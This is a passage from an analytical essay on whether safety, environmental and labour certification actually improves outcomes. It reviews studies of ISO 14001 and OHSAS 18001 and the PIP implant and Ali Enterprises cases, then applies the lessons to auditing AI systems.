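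Ghahramani and Summala found no effect of certification across six companies, three of them certified, and concluded that OHSAS 18001 does not guarantee improved safety. Two of the certified companies didn't clearly improve, which is good evidence for that conclusion. But certification might still reduce injuries by an average of 20%, an effect that three certified companies are too few to reveal. The researchers also suspected that some departments deliberately left injuries unrecorded, especially after certification.

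### Sixteen studies of ISO 14001

The evidence on the environmental standard is more extensive and more mixed. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) summarises 16 earlier studies that measured pollution or energy use instead of asking managers for their impressions. Eight found that certification was associated with better results, six found no significant difference, and two found improvement on some measures but not others.

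A simple count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Four of the six studies that found no difference made simple comparisons of 72 to 126 factories or firms, and could easily have missed a moderate effect, but another covered 7,899 American factories. One favourable study had no uncertified factories for comparison, so its finding that 75% of certified factories reduced their toxic emissions may only reflect a general decline.

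*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* (2016), one of the more careful studies to find no significant effect, examined 12 years of data from 66 manufacturers in Sweden with an ISO 14001 system and 50 without one. It allowed for the improvements that firms were already making before they adopted the standard, which deals with part of the selection problem. The certified firms' rate of improvement did not change significantly more than that of the others in any of six environmental areas. There were hints that certification helped with energy and waste, and that uncertified firms did better on air emissions.

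Barla (2007) studied monthly discharges into water from 37 pulp and paper mills in Quebec. After certification, mills released significantly less of the organic matter that uses up oxygen in rivers, but their discharges of suspended solids didn't change significantly. A manager could truthfully report either that pollution had fallen after certification or that it had shown no significant change, depending on the pollutant.

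Sometimes improving one measure makes another worse. Jeong and Lee (2022) found that South Korean plants certified to ISO 14001 reduced their pollution but became less energy-efficient, because they installed more environmental equipment, which uses energy. Judging the standard's overall effect would require weighing cleaner air and water against higher energy use, and ISO 14001 leaves that judgment to the company.

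### The favourable study of 2025

*Greener standards, cleaner production?* also presents new results for 512 large listed companies between 2013 and 2022. The researchers measured the share of each company's sites that were certified, then predicted the company's energy use from that share, its energy use the previous year and several other factors. This method suits energy use because factories and machinery change slowly.

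A rise of one percentage point in the share of a company's sites that were certified was associated with 0.18% less energy per unit of output in the same year, 0.14% lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy, and a slightly larger share of renewable energy. Going from no certified sites to all of them would correspond to about 16% less energy per unit of output in the first year. Certification was not significantly associated with how clean the companies' remaining fossil fuels were.

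The result depends heavily on the statistical method. When the researchers ran simpler models on the same data, the connection almost disappeared. They argue that the simpler models are biased because a company's past energy use can affect its decision to seek certificates. They may be right, but their preferred method doesn't rule out hidden causes either, and they describe their findings as associations.

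Their long-run estimates are hard to believe. The model finds that energy use per unit of output carries over almost completely from year to year, with a coefficient of 0.966. To get the long-run effect, the researchers divide the first-year effect by what doesn't carry over:

0.179/(1 − 0.966) ≈ 5.3

They interpret this as a 5.3% reduction for each additional percentage point of certified sites. On that reading, a company that went from no certified sites to all of them would eventually cut its energy use per unit of output by more than 99%. The first-year figures are more plausible, but they still need to be confirmed by another method.

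### Doing only the minimum

Results probably differ mostly because some companies apply the standard more seriously than others. Two factories can hold the same certificate even though one has redesigned its production and the other has mainly written procedures. Researchers call the second case symbolic adoption.

Ferrón Vílchez (2016), in *Does symbolism benefit environmental and business performance*, compared different ways of adopting ISO 14001 among 1,214 manufacturers in seven countries. Only adopters that monitored a wide range of environmental harms had real improvements in environmental performance. An earlier American study by Aravind and Christmann similarly found that certified factories that put little time or money into maintaining their systems did no better than uncertified ones.

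These findings explain why the average effect across all certified companies can be close to zero. Suppose a standard reduces pollution by 15% at the third of companies that apply it seriously and has no effect at the rest. The average reduction is 5%, which a study of a hundred companies would probably miss. However, the companies that apply the standard seriously might have cut their pollution anyway, so comparisons among certified companies have the same selection problem. Ferrón Vílchez adjusted for selection, but no adjustment can fully capture how much a company's managers care about pollution.

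It remains unclear how common symbolic adoption is. In *The dark side of ISO 14001*, Ferrón Vílchez (2017) analysed an OECD survey of 1,961 factories. She classed a factory as symbolic if its manager called corporate image a very important motive for environmental practices but reported improvement on at most two of five kinds of environmental impact. After adjusting for other factors, she found that the odds of having a certificate were 1.69 times as high for symbolic factories as for others.

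This result supports the critics less strongly than it seems to, because before adjustment the symbolic factories were certified less often than the others. Of the 535 symbolic factories, 154 (29%) had a certificate, compared with 491 (34%) of the other 1,426. The symbolic factories have higher odds only after the model adjusts separately for environmental improvement and image, the two factors that define the symbolic category. The paper also wrongly describes the odds ratio as a 62.84% increase in the probability of certification. For a factory with a 30% chance of being certified, odds 1.69 times as high would mean a 42% chance.

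The classification is also rough, because a factory that had already cleaned up its production might have little left to improve and would count as symbolic. Still, about a quarter of the certified factories cared a great deal about image and reported little recent improvement, and a customer couldn't have identified them from the certificate.

Auditors are supposed to detect superficial adoption, but they may miss it. Boiral interviewed 189 employees at companies using ISO standards and heard complaints about excessive bureaucracy and audits that lacked rigour (cited in Ferrón Vílchez).

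### Breast implants filled with industrial silicone

From about 2000, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the required medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants by the time French investigators uncovered the fraud in 2010. Preliminary studies found that the implants ruptured more often than others, and many women had surgery to remove them.

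EU law didn't allow PIP to sell implants without an outside check, so PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body, meaning a government had put it forward as competent to check products under a particular EU law. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, explain that TÜV Rheinland had to inspect PIP's quality system, examine the file describing the implant's design, and carry out surveillance to check that PIP kept following the approved system.

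TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and approved it every time. It announced all eight visits in advance, never physically inspected the implants, and never audited PIP's business records.

Checking the records might not have exposed the fraud, because PIP falsified invoices and kept its purchases of industrial silicone out of its books. Testing implants would have been harder to evade. PIP used the approved and industrial gels at random, so a single implant might have contained the approved one. But if half the implants contained industrial silicone, a laboratory that could tell the gels apart would have missed the fraud in only about 3% of random samples of five.

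Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the certifier's duties were. In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. If they had evidence that a device might not comply, however, they had to take all necessary steps to meet their obligations. It also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can claim damages.

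Under the ruling, a certifier had to act on evidence of fraud but had no general duty to make the checks most likely to uncover it. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen think it very unlikely that announced inspections alone would detect a fraud like PIP's. They add that certification isn't designed to find fraud and depends largely on companies' willingness to follow the rules.

German and French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had done enough. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, finding that the certifier had neither known nor had reason to know about the fraud before she received her implants. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, partly because US regulators had already raised problems with PIP in 2000. An appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015. In January 2017 the Toulon court again found the certifier liable, this time in a case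 with more than 20,000 claimants, and TÜV Rheinland appealed.

### The fire at Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. About three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a labour standard published by the American organisation Social Accountability International. SA8000 covers child labour, forced labour, health and safety, union rights, discrimination, discipline, working hours, pay and management systems.

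Many of the workers couldn't escape because the exits were locked and the windows were barred. RINA had relied on a local company for the audit. The auditors were supposed to check health and safety, among other things, but they either overlooked these dangers or accepted them.

The bars on the factory's windows were visible to anyone, whereas an auditor couldn't have identified PIP's silicone gel by looking at an implant. A factory can unlock its doors for the day of an audit, but it can't easily add an exit or hide the bars. Auditors who walked the escape routes from each floor, or asked workers in private which doors they could use, would have had a good chance of noticing the danger.

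A Pakistani court later convicted two men of deliberately starting the fire. The auditors couldn't have predicted arson, but a factory needs usable exits however a fire starts.

Both cases count against relying on a certificate as evidence of conformity. Patients and clothing retailers could see the certificates but couldn't check the gel or the factory exits themselves. The cases don't disprove the claim that conformity guarantees a good outcome, because a defender can say that neither company really conformed. PIP broke the rules on silicone, and a factory with locked exits doesn't meet a standard that requires a safe workplace.

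### Who chooses and pays the auditor

PIP was TÜV Rheinland's client, and under SA8000, ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001, the company that wants the certificate hires and pays the certifier. The patients and workers the checks were meant to protect didn't choose the certifier and couldn't dismiss it.

A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. Thorough audits also cost more, and a company that only wants the certificate has little reason to pay for extra days on site. But a certifier whose certificates prove worthless can lose its reputation or accreditation, or be held liable in court. These penalties usually come only after a disaster, and only if someone traces it to the audit. At PIP, the certifier made its first visit 12 years before the fraud came to light.

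The way auditors are paid doesn't fully explain the failure. There is no evidence that TÜV Rheinland knew about the silicone, and an auditor paid by the French state would also have missed it if it had made the same eight announced visits without opening an implant. Changing who pays would probably help most if combined with stricter rules on what auditors must do. For example, a regulator could assign certifiers at random and pay them from a common fund to which all companies contribute, so that a certifier would lose no business by failing a client.

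The EU's 2017 Regulation on medical devices tightened checks by requiring the notified bodies that certify devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, but manufacturers still choose and pay these bodies.

### From injuries and emissions to AI

The American safety study is a good reason to take AI management standards seriously, because it suggests that a standard can prevent harm without setting any threshold. How far this applies to AI depends on the kind of harm. Some AI failures, such as a driverless car hitting someone or a chatbot revealing a customer's medical records, resemble workplace injuries in that nearly everyone agrees fewer would be better. A company that investigates each such incident and corrects its cause could plausibly improve as the certified workplaces did.

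Fairness is harder to measure. If a certified lender narrows the gap in false positive rates between two groups but widens the gap in predictive values, people will disagree about whether the outcome has improved. The Korean plants faced a similar conflict between pollution and energy, but researchers could measure both. A lender usually can't measure both gaps, because it doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid.

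Companies also have weaker reasons to fix ethical problems in AI systems. An injured worker misses work and wasted energy raises the bill, so a safety or environmental system can save the company money. A reliable applicant whom the software wrongly refuses goes elsewhere and may never learn of the mistake. If certification worked at the American sites partly because managers already wanted fewer injuries, it may do less where managers lose little from the harm. The studies don't test this, but it gives reason to expect more symbolic adoption in AI ethics than in workplace safety.

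The American researchers could also draw on facts that the law made thousands of employers report every year, whether or not they had a certificate. Nobody studying AI has comparable data yet. For AI, a regulator could require a random sample of lenders to report complaints, reversed decisions and approval rates by group. After several years, researchers could compare certified and uncertified lenders as Viswanathan and colleagues compared workplaces. The comparison could show whether certification had changed approval rates, but it wouldn't settle which rates were fair.

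AI auditors may have one advantage over those who visited PIP, which is that they can test a product without cutting it open. With access to a lending tool, they could submit thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and repeat the test without warning a month later. They would need to test the version that banks use, since a provider could prepare a fairer one for the audit. The AI Act relies on much the same system of notified bodies for some products, so the choice between announced visits and surprise tests will matter there too.
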